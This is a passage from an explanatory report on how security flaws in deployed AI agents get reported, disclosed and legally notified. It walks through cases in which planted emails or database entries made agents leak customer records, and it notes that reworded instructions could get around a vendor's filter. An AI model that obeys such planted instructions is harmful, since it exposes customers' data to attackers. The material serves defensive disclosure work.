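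Neither McDonald's nor the researchers could easily find out whether Paradox.ai's other customers had the same flaw. Paradox.ai said they did not and called the oversight an isolated incident. Krebs on Security (2025) doubted that description because of other recent breaches involving Paradox.ai employees in Vietnam. Outsiders usually have to take a vendor's word on this, which is a reason to ask the vendor directly which other customers it has checked. Paradox.ai has since set up an email address for security reports and announced a bug bounty, according to AI Magazine (2025).

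### A copied customer-service agent

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes tests on an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent was a simplified replica, so Zenity had no live deployer to protect. The consultancy McKinsey had built the original, a customer-service agent, and Microsoft had shown it in a video as an example of what the platform could do. Zenity connected the replica to a small file of account data and to customer records in Salesforce, a sales database. Emails with planted instructions made the replica send out the whole file and dozens of customer records without any employee clicking on anything.

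Zenity reported this to Microsoft on 21 February 2025 because the replica ran on Microsoft's platform. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. The next day Zenity found that its original emails no longer worked. On 28 April Microsoft rated the flaw critical and awarded Zenity an $8,000 bounty. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a filter for hostile text. Wagenseil reported that Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, said reworded instructions would get around it. Zenity sells security for AI agents and gains from such doubts, but rewording is a known weakness of these filters. Mindgard likewise warns in its policy that it may treat a mitigation as incomplete if simple rewording defeats it.

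Microsoft, the vendor, was the right company to tell first, because its filter could protect every company on the platform from the reported text. But Zenity also traced the danger to McKinsey's choice to let an email from anyone trigger the agent. Microsoft's filter did not change that setting, and only McKinsey could restrict the senders or reduce what the agent could read.

Zenity's published timeline lists exchanges with Microsoft and none with McKinsey. A test on a replica cannot prove that McKinsey's agent would have leaked anything, since the original may have had protections that the copy lacked. That uncertainty is only a weak reason not to warn McKinsey, though any warning should be worded carefully. Other companies may have copied the design from Microsoft's video, and Microsoft was in the best position to warn them.

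### A tool server that nobody maintained

All four rules failed for a tool server that Anthropic had published as an example for programmers. The server connected agents to SQLite, a widely used database program. Anthropic archived the code and stopped maintaining it on 29 May 2025, but by then people had copied it more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an SQL injection flaw in the server that let an attacker store instructions in the database. An agent that later read the instructions might follow them and email customer data to the attacker.

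Trend Micro, a security company, reported the flaw privately on 11 June 2025. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and that the flaw was out of scope, and it planned no patch. This answer has some merit, because Anthropic had clearly labelled the code as unfit for live use, as Trend Micro acknowledges, and a patch to the original would not have repaired the copies. But it would have given the owners of those copies a tested fix from a source they trusted, and the fix for SQL injection is well established and simple.

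Anthropic did not issue a patch, so owners of copies had to repair their own. Trend Micro could see how many copies were on the code-sharing site GitHub, but not which companies ran one inside a working agent. It thought many probably did but gave no count. Programmers often copy example code just to study it, so the number of exposed agents may be far below 5,000. A coordinator would have had no list of the exposed agents either. Trend Micro published the flaw with repair instructions, which was the only practical way to reach owners nobody could identify, but attackers could read the article too.

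Some abandoned code has a new maintainer. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examines a similar flaw in Anthropic's example tool server for Postgres, another database. Anthropic retired that server on 10 July 2025, but one of its packages still had 21,000 downloads a week in August. At least one copy of the server had received a patch. A researcher who finds a flaw in abandoned code should therefore look for copies that someone still maintains and tell those maintainers before publishing, so that users of the old version can switch to a patched one.

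There are too many faulty tool servers for individual letters to be practical. The security company TrendAI counted 2,259 with confirmed security issues, excluding those whose only fault was not asking users to log in.

### Sending one report to several recipients

FLARE-AI is a reporting form meant to spare researchers this repeated work. Longpre and colleagues built it after comparing 12 existing systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. From the comparison and the interviews, they identified five problems.

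| Problem | What the study found | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers did not know of existing channels, and few knew of coordinators | Lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| Scope is unclear | Systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them differently | Accepts every kind and sorts them with three yes-or-no questions |
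| Forms ask for different information | The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest has 53 | Requires 6 fields and offers up to 30, depending on earlier answers |
| Recipients rarely share reports | There was little sign that AI developers share reports with competitors | Sends one report to all the recipients that the reporter selects |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Few systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material | Stops such reports and directs the reporter to the proper authorities |

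After the reporter answers the yes-or-no questions and names the affected system, FLARE-AI suggests recipients. The list includes the developer if the reporter names a model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the flaw is a security flaw, and public incident databases if the flaw has already caused harm. The reporter decides which to include, and the system sends the report by email or directly to the recipient's software, in a standard format that computers can sort. The design also allows developers to receive the full technical report while incident databases receive only public information. A reporter who doesn't trust the system can download the finished report and send it by hand.

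FLARE-AI's design draws on a 2025 proposal for shared flaw reporting by Longpre and a wider group of researchers. They argued that reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible across companies. They also wanted a broad definition of a reportable flaw, which FLARE-AI adopts. The later survey supports the complaint about compatibility. Researchers had asked its authors where to report flaws that affected several AI developers, and often the answer was to fill in several forms, each with its own requirements.

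This approach suits a weakness that several companies' models share, but it is less suited to the hotel chain's agent, where one product has faults in several layers. FLARE-AI's recipients are AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and flaw databases, so the researcher would still have to find the hotel chain and the tool server's maintainer. None of the 32 organisations consulted was a hotel group, retailer or bank of the kind that runs an agent for its customers. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, for example from one company's service to another's product. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

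### The danger of leaks

The main objection to notifying more parties is that it makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC illustrates this by supposing that each of *n* parties independently leaks with probability *p*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. It sets *p* at one in a thousand, which makes the chance about 1% with 10 parties, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. For the 1,643 vendors in the Log4j case, the same formula gives 81%.

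The value of *p* is only an example, since nobody has good figures on how often companies leak. With this value, the chance of a leak is 0.3% if the researcher tells the hotel chain, the vendor and the tool server's maintainer, and about 18% if the vendor's other 200 customers hear as well. The risk of a leak is therefore a strong reason not to tell every deployer in advance, but hardly a reason not to tell the few companies that can repair something.

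Another weakness of a shared reporting system, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, is that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. They reply that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and that the reporter controls who receives them. This protects the system itself, but each recipient still holds a copy, and a reporter who can reach dozens of organisations with a few clicks may send the details to some that have no use for them.

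To reduce leaks, CERT/CC recommends short embargoes, which it considers more reliable than limiting the number of parties. Even a case with few vendors can involve hundreds of people once each company brings in its own staff. Notifying companies in stages also helps, because a company told on the last day has little time to leak anything.

There is less to keep secret about prompt injection, because attackers already know that agents may obey text in emails and reviews. But they may not know that a particular company's agent can change prices or open other guests' bookings. A vendor can therefore warn all its customers to restrict their agents' permissions without mentioning the report that prompted the warning.

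Even if nobody leaks, the recipients may disagree about when to publish. The platform vendor might fix its part of a shared flaw in a day and want to tell its customers, while the tool server's maintainer needs another month. The vendor's customers have a claim to be told, but the tool server's customers also have a claim to be protected until their fix is ready. CERT/CC sees no single right answer and advises the parties to keep talking and to plan for an early leak.

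## How long to wait before publishing

A researcher can settle part of this disagreement in advance by setting a disclosure deadline in the first report. The details become public on that date whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. This gives the company time to work undisturbed and gives its users some assurance that the company can't delay the fix indefinitely.

### What deadlines achieve

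Google Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, adopted deadlines because letting vendors choose the publication date had worked poorly. Its researchers had done so for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and vendors left some flaws unrepaired. In an explanation of its policy last revised in July 2025, Google Project Zero (2019) counts 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, of which it published only 95 before users had a patch. Since February 2015, vendors have been able to get a 14-day grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within the 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. About one in eight of these fixes therefore came during the grace period, so some vendors do seem to work towards the deadline.

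These figures don't show how fast the same vendors would have moved without a deadline. Google says one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, but it also acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports before those without a deadline. As a result, those vendors may have taken longer to handle other researchers' reports. A vendor also has more reason to worry about Google than about a lone researcher.

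*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how publishing a flaw changes a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment. Publication multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. If the chance were otherwise constant, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than makers of closed software. The study measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication. Its data are also much older than any hosted AI agent.

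Google's Project Zero defends publishing unpatched flaws, but its argument gives little support for doing so with agents. Project Zero's reports usually describe one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine. Anyone skilled enough to find the others could probably have found a different way in, so Google thinks publication makes little difference to attackers in the short term. But it concedes that attackers do wait for reports of design flaws and logic errors that take little extra work to exploit. Most flaws in agents are of that sort. The missing check in McHire's interface could be exploited as it stood, and a planted instruction is just text.

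### The deadlines now in use

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC discloses a flaw 45 days after first learning of it, whether or not vendors have a fix. CERT/CC considers 45 days already a hard deadline for a large organisation to meet, and sees no public benefit in announcing a flaw sooner if nobody is exploiting it. It discloses sooner if there are active attacks or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires changing a standard or the core of an operating system.

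Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in effect from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, Google waited 30 days after the patch before publishing, so that users could install it. A patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, Google published on day 90, unless a patch was due within a 14-day grace period. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor had 7 days instead of 90.

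In July 2025 Google began a trial of publishing the vendor's name, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, was concerned about companies that build a supplier's code into their own products. Such a company may not learn that the supplier has a fix, and its users stay exposed until the company ships that fix.

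Google replaced the 90+30 rule on 13 November 2026. It now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has patched it (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). If a vendor releases a patch on day 83, users have a week to install it before the details are published, instead of 30 days. The 90-day period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Silvanovich (2026) gives the reasons in *Policy and Disclosure*. Language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner. They also help attackers work out what a patch repairs, so quickly that Google now treats the delay between patch and attack as roughly zero. Waiting longer to publish after a patch therefore gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero also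 finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

Three days later, Anthropic cut its own waiting period before publishing from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for all others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The new limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports to other companies from 1 January 2027. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, they do not apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, so a researcher who finds a weakness in Claude cannot hold the company to them.

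OpenAI sets no deadline for publishing the flaws it finds in others' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unreachable or fails to act diligently, if the law requires publication, or if publication is essential to protect users or the public interest. These exceptions are broad enough to justify almost any publication date, so a vendor cannot plan for one. OpenAI explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it set no deadline because AI would find more bugs of greater complexity, which developers might need longer to fix. A year and a half later, Google and Anthropic were dealing with the same increase and concluded that the extra time would put users at too much risk.

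Under all these policies, the wait runs from the first report to publication, but how long it is useful to wait depends on what has to happen in that time. For a deployed agent, there are three main possibilities.

### A hosted agent that the vendor repairs for everyone

When a vendor hosts the agent, customers do not need extra days to install a repair, and attackers cannot study the patch because it never leaves the vendor's computers. Both facts favour a short wait before publishing. Paradox.ai confirmed that it had repaired McHire little more than a day after the report, and delaying publication beyond that point did not help job applicants.

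The vendor may still have good reasons to ask for more time. It has to check that the fix does not break its customers' agents, and afterwards it should search its logs and tell the customers whose data leaked. Microsoft took 62 days to block the emails that made Zenity's replica leak data. Until the fix is ready, publication helps attackers more than it helps customers, who have nothing to install and can only switch the agent off or restrict it.

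The researcher and the vendor could also agree to publish once the repair works, without setting a date. This works if the vendor responds to reports. But a hosted repair leaves few public traces, so if the vendor does nothing, its customers may never find out. It is reasonable to publish within days of both sides testing the repair, with CERT/CC's 45 days as the outer limit. The deployer should still be warned at the start. A deployer that has leaked personal data may also have to notify the authorities much sooner, whatever date it has agreed with the researcher.

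### Software that each deployer must update

The faulty tool server in the hotel example needs a different schedule, because the other hotel groups have to install the patch themselves, and a group may need a week just to find out which version it runs. Google's extra 30 days were meant to give users time to install patches, and they are still plausibly justified when the deployers are small firms without security staff.

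A patch for open-source software also discloses the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. Google Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if nobody has labelled it as a security fix. Attackers have a strong incentive to compare the code, and most hotel groups don't have the time. If the researcher withholds the explanation after the patch is out, the hotel groups may be the only ones who don't know how urgent it is to install it.

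Setting a separate date for each piece of information is better than arguing about one date for all of them. The maintainer can announce a release day in advance, as OpenSSL did, and publish the advisory with the patch. The researcher can hold back the steps that reproduce the flaw for a few more weeks. An attacker with a good AI tool may not need those steps, so the delay protects less than it used to, but it does the hotel groups almost no harm.

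Waiting to publish does not help if nobody will write the patch. When a vendor says it will not fix a flaw, Google publishes the details because it then considers the report an ordinary bug, which people can discuss openly. Anthropic, for example, declined to patch its archived SQLite server after Trend Micro reported a flaw in it. Waiting the full 90 days would have left the owners of thousands of copies uninformed, with no patch at the end.

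### A weakness that companies can only reduce

Nobody can set a date for a complete repair of prompt injection, so a researcher who waits for one may never publish.

The best argument for a longer wait is that some defences take a long time to develop. Google made an exception and allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that many companies had to work around together. CERT/CC also extends its waiting period when a fix requires changing a standard. Changing how agent platforms separate outside text from instructions could be as large a project, and publishing wording that works against every product built on a given model too early would expose all of them at once.

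Deployers can reduce the risk from an agent before the underlying vulnerability is fixed. A hotel chain, for example, can immediately remove its agent's power to change prices, but it will do so only if someone tells it that the danger is real. A general warning reveals little to attackers, so there is a case for publishing at least that without a fixed wait. A sound compromise is to set a deadline for a change that the deployer can complete, such as narrower permissions or an approval step, and to publish once it is in place. The wording of the successful attack can stay private for longer, or permanently, because readers of an advisory need to know what the agent could do and which permission allowed it.

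### The 2026 dispute over embargoes

All of these schedules depend on a flaw staying secret for at least a few weeks. In 2026 many open-source maintainers stopped believing that this was realistic, because AI tools had made flaws easy to find and the number of reports had risen sharply. The maintainer of the file-copying project rclone said, in comments that Willison (2026) collected in August, that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

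The argument began in April on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer, was tempted to assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found with a language model, and to stop working on such flaws under embargo. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, replied that independent groups using AI were already reporting the same flaw before its embargo had ended. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) used this to argue against embargoes. If two well-meaning groups have found a flaw, a criminal may have found it too and would not report it. Bachmeyer added that secrecy slows the repair, and concluded that maintainers should assume such flaws are already public and fix them in the open.

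A participant writing as ROI AI answered that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. ROI AI had also sent about a dozen reports to one large project without hearing that any was a duplicate. Bachmeyer pointed out that projects had often stopped replying to AI-generated reports, and suspected that ROI AI was a machine promoting a product. Lang's observation carries more weight because Lang receives reports, but it included no count, so maintainers can't use it to estimate what share of flaws somebody else will find during an embargo.

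Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. Someone using Anthropic's Claude found a path traversal flaw in it, which lets a visitor request files outside the folder that a website is supposed to share, and reported it privately. In August, Madhavapeddy posted a fix publicly so that others could review it, which normally takes days. About ten minutes later, his own website was receiving requests that tested for the flaw, according to *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026).

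Automated scanners test websites for this common kind of flaw all the time, so some of those requests might have arrived anyway. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is firmer evidence. He told an AI agent only roughly where to look, and it found several related problems in the code and built a working exploit for one in under a minute. He concludes that the rumour of a flaw is now enough for an agent to find and exploit it, which is a problem for embargoes that depend on hiding details. He cites an earlier test in which an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, but only one without them. He also cites an industry figure for the average time from patch to attack, which fell from around 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days now, meaning that attacks tend to start before the patch. That average leaves out the many flaws that attackers ignore.

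Several projects have since changed their rules. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, now want low- and medium-severity flaws reported in their public bug tracker. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, supports them mainly because embargoes make volunteers' work harder. A maintainer working in secret cannot use the project's public testing system or ask the usual people to review the code, and has to remember who knows what about each flaw. Bressers admits that the benefits of openness are still speculation and that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers.

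The Linux kernel's maintainers treat any bug found with AI help as public from the start, because they assume that several researchers tend to find the same bug within a day. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the reporter posts the fix and a description of it openly, but sends the steps that trigger the bug only to the maintainers. For other security bugs, the usual limit on secrecy is seven days.

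Red Hat, which packages open-source software for businesses, has defended coordinated disclosure. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that however fast AI works, disclosure still needs a process that people run and trust. MuyLinux's Spanish article of the same title, *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), says that maintainers, distributors and operators all need clear information and enough time to protect their users. A distributor such as Red Hat has an obvious interest in hearing about vulnerabilities early. It also has customers running older versions, and if a fix is published without warning, they remain exposed until someone adapts the patch for those versions.

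Embargoes also fail because people break them. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) complained in November that a security company had published a serious flaw about six hours before the vendor's patch. Space Rogue's employer, Semgrep, had used its own advance notice to prepare protections for customers and kept quiet.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

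The largest test of coordination in 2026 concerned PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Wiz reported two critical flaws to PHP's maintainers on 24 August. Another firm, Calif, found one of them independently with an OpenAI model. According to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduced, the maintainers acknowledged Wiz's report on 21 September, after 28 days, and patches and details came out together on 21 October, after 58 days.

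OpenAI, which describes its role in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, drew a general procedure from the experience. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build a fix and test it, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example.
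3. The responders bring in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

The maintainers decide which organisations to tell about a flaw early, based on whom each one protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. They reconsider the publication date if the flaw leaks, attackers start to use it or the repair stalls. OpenAI did not specify how long the wait should be and asked maintainers and operators for advice.

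The PHP case partly supports both sides. Two firms found the same flaw at about the same time, as critics of embargoes would predict. But coordination allowed hosting companies to have defences ready on the day of publication, which a public bug report in August would not have done. Even so, a video helped other people develop exploits, which spread on 21 October. The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, because curl's maintainers still take serious reports privately and OpenAI's plan is meant only for critical flaws in software that many products share. For flaws that fall between those two cases, a week or two of secrecy is easier to defend than three months.

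### What carries over to deployed agents

The oss-security dispute applies in full to tool servers and agent platforms that companies run themselves, because in this respect they are ordinary software. In another of Madhavapeddy's examples, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, about 20 hours after an advisory was published. A company that installs updates once a month would have been too late whichever side had won the dispute.

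For a hosted agent, there is little reason to work on a fix in public. Outsiders cannot see the code, so they cannot review or test the fix, and the vendor's staff lose nothing by working privately. Attackers cannot read the patch either, but they can talk to any agent on a public website. Google could reasonably say in 2025 that announcing that a flaw exists in a large product gave attackers nothing useful. A notice that a named hotel chain's booking agent has an unrepaired access flaw is much more specific, and an attacker with an AI tool could start testing the agent within minutes. Early announcements of the kind Willis introduced are therefore a poor fit for a single deployer's agent. They suit a widely used platform better, because hundreds of companies use it and naming it does not reveal a particular weakness.

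Rediscovery is probably more likely for some AI agents than for others. Many people test the leading models and coding agents, so a researcher who finds a prompt injection in one of them should assume that others have found it too. Fewer people examine the agent of one regional insurer, although cheap automated tools could change that. Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for either group, and the duplicate reports that Lang described concerned code that anyone can download.

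### Intervals in practice

The agent cases below don't follow any of the published deadlines closely. Carroll and Curry published their McHire findings soon after Paradox.ai confirmed the repair. Zenity waited about 100 days after Microsoft's fix, until a security conference in August 2025. The delay didn't further protect Microsoft's customers from the reported emails, and it left companies that had copied the agent's design without a public warning about its open trigger. Trend Micro published in under two weeks because Anthropic had already declined to write a patch. Somebody chose to publish all three cases, so they aren't evidence of what happens when a company quietly repairs a reported flaw or ignores the report.

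| Case | What the repair involved | First report | Days to fix | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McHire (Paradox.ai and McDonald's) | Vendor repaired a hosted product | 30 June 2025 | 1 | 9 |
| Customer-service replica on Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | Vendor filtered known attacks on a hosted platform; the weakness remains | 21 February 2025 | 62 | About 165 |
| SQLite tool server (Anthropic) | Owners had to repair their own copies | 11 June 2025 | No patch from Anthropic | 13 |

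## What the law requires companies to report

A researcher and a company can negotiate a publication date, but they cannot change the legal reporting deadlines that some companies face. Most of these deadlines start with an event, such as an attack or a leak of personal data. A company that learns its agent could email customer records to strangers may not have to tell any authority, but if it learns that the agent has already done so, it may have to report the leak within a day.

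### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and hardware that companies supply in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026. They apply to the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. For an agent, the manufacturer is usually the vendor, but a shop that publishes its own mobile app is also a manufacturer, even if an outside studio wrote the code. A volunteer who gives away an open-source tool server and earns nothing from it is not a manufacturer. Organisations that support open-source projects over the long term have lighter reporting duties.

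A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The Act defines a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. An example of a severe incident is an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers the product's updates.

| Step | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
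|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the early warning must include a title, the names of the manufacturer and the product, and any EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. The manufacturer doesn't have to describe the general nature of the flaw and of the attack until the 72-hour notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a mitigation or a full repair, so a vendor that can only filter known prompt injections still has to file one.

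The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware that someone is exploiting the flaw, not when a researcher's email arrives. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) defines awareness as having "a reasonable degree of certainty" of the exploitation after a prompt initial assessment. The final guidance of 27 July gives awareness the same meaning as in two other EU laws, the GDPR and NIS2, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty continues after the product's support period ends, so a vendor that has stopped maintaining a tool server it sold must still report attacks on it. The Act's provisions on fines are not among those that started early.

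Each report goes through ENISA's online platform to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The CSIRT normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. During an embargo, the report therefore reaches recipients the researcher did not choose. The first CSIRT can delay passing the report on, and the Act gives an ongoing coordinated disclosure as one possible reason. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and the CSIRT may do so if the manufacturer does not. The draft guidance allowed manufacturers to give the details only to the customers concerned, so the public may hear nothing at this stage.

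### Flaws that nobody has exploited

The Act's preamble states that vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. This is sensible because a central government database of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and the government might use the flaws itself. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and critics fear that state hackers can use the reports.

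The European rule depends on evidence of an attack, which is its weakness. An agent that obeys planted text uses its normal permissions, so a theft may look like ordinary work in the company's logs. A company that keeps few logs is less likely to find reliable evidence, and without it the rule doesn't require a report.

From December 2027, some duties will apply even if no one has exploited the vulnerability. Manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy, and they will have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed and report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maintainer. If a vendor built the hotel chain's faulty tool server into its own installed product, the vendor would have to report the missing check to the server's maintainer even if no attacker had used it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance waives this requirement if the maintainer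 already knows about the vulnerability or the component no longer has a maintainer.

Anyone, including a researcher, may voluntarily report a vulnerability in a covered product to a national team or to ENISA. ENISA planned to add voluntary reporting to its platform after the September launch.

### Agents that run on someone else's computers

The Act leaves out many agents that people use in a web browser. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the final guidance does not count software as a product just because people can use it remotely. Under the guidance, an app installed on a phone is covered, but a web application used only in a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of a covered product. The guidance is the Commission's interpretation and does not bind courts.

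The exception covers what the Act calls remote data processing. The manufacturer must have designed the remote software, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it. Suppose a shop commissions an agent for its own app. If the app's help function stops working without the agent, the agent counts as part of the app, and the shop must report an attack on it. If the shop instead rents a vendor's standard hosted platform, the exception probably doesn't cover the platform, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The shop might then not have to report the same attack.

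The Act probably would not have covered McHire, even if criminals had copied its records, because applicants used it through a website. It does cover products like Cursor's code editor, which programmers install. If attackers used a flaw in the editor's agent against users, Cursor would have 24 hours to send the early warning.

### National coordinators and incidents under NIS2

The EU regulates hosted services mainly through the NIS2 Directive, a 2022 law on the security of important organisations. Each member state implements the directive through national law, and Article 12 requires each to name a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) to coordinate vulnerability disclosure. A researcher can report to the CSIRT, anonymously if necessary, and it can help to find the responsible company and negotiate a publication date. The CSIRT handles vulnerabilities in services as well as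 products, so a researcher can use it for a hosted agent that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover.

NIS2 also requires the organisations it covers to report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. It covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers, including those that sell software as a service, so the vendor of a hosted agent platform will often have this duty. The vendor's customers may not, because the directive's list of sectors includes banks, hospitals, railways and online marketplaces, but not hotels or ordinary shops.

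One NIS2 duty may start before any attack. Under Article 23, a covered organisation must tell customers who may be affected by a "significant cyber threat" what they can do about it. A cyber threat includes a circumstance that could cause damage, so a platform vendor with a serious unfixed flaw may have to warn its customers to restrict their agents. However, the vendor could argue that a flaw known only to one honest researcher is not yet a significant cyber threat.

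### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, so the vendor of an agent can be a provider, as can the company behind the language model. A provider must report an incident once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Other serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

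Under the EU AI Act, a flaw that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident, and most shopping and booking agents are not high-risk systems. A hiring agent might be high-risk, because Annex III lists AI that companies use to select or filter job applicants.

Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules (A&O Shearman, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and moving the start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The delay does not cover Chapter IX, but it does cover the article that defines high-risk systems, so the most likely reading is that Article 73 has little to apply to until December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025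 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

### Personal-data breaches

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more deployers, because it applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data in the EU. It defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security, malicious or not, that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access.

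The main duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a shop's agent, this is normally the shop. Under Article 33, the controller must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. A vendor that handles the records on the shop's behalf is a processor and must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. The shop must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it does not report.

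In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting reports to high-risk breaches and giving companies 96 hours to file them. The 72-hour rule applies until such a change becomes law.

### The United States

American federal agencies have clearer duties towards researchers than most American companies do. In 2020 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which ordered civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies and gradually extend them to all their internet-accessible systems. Agencies also had to tell CISA about any credible new vulnerability in commercial software or services that was likely to affect others, even if nobody had exploited it. An agency that learned of such a flaw in a vendor's AI agent would therefore have to report it, but a private customer had no such duty.

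Private companies that deploy AI agents mostly face rules about reporting incidents rather than vulnerabilities. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack or breach after deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. Banking groups have asked the commission to withdraw the rule. Health care and finance have their own federal breach rules, and a 2022 law required CISA to write a rule making critical infrastructure operators report incidents within 72 hours.

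For an ordinary shop, state breach laws matter most. Every state has one, but they define a breach differently. California's law applies only if someone acquired the data, while New York's also applies if someone only accessed it. Both generally cover a login with its password, or a person's name combined with something more sensitive, such as a social security number or a bank account number with its access code. Neither law would normally have covered the names, email addresses and phone numbers exposed through McHire. When California's law does apply, companies have 30 days to tell the people affected.

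### One stranger's record

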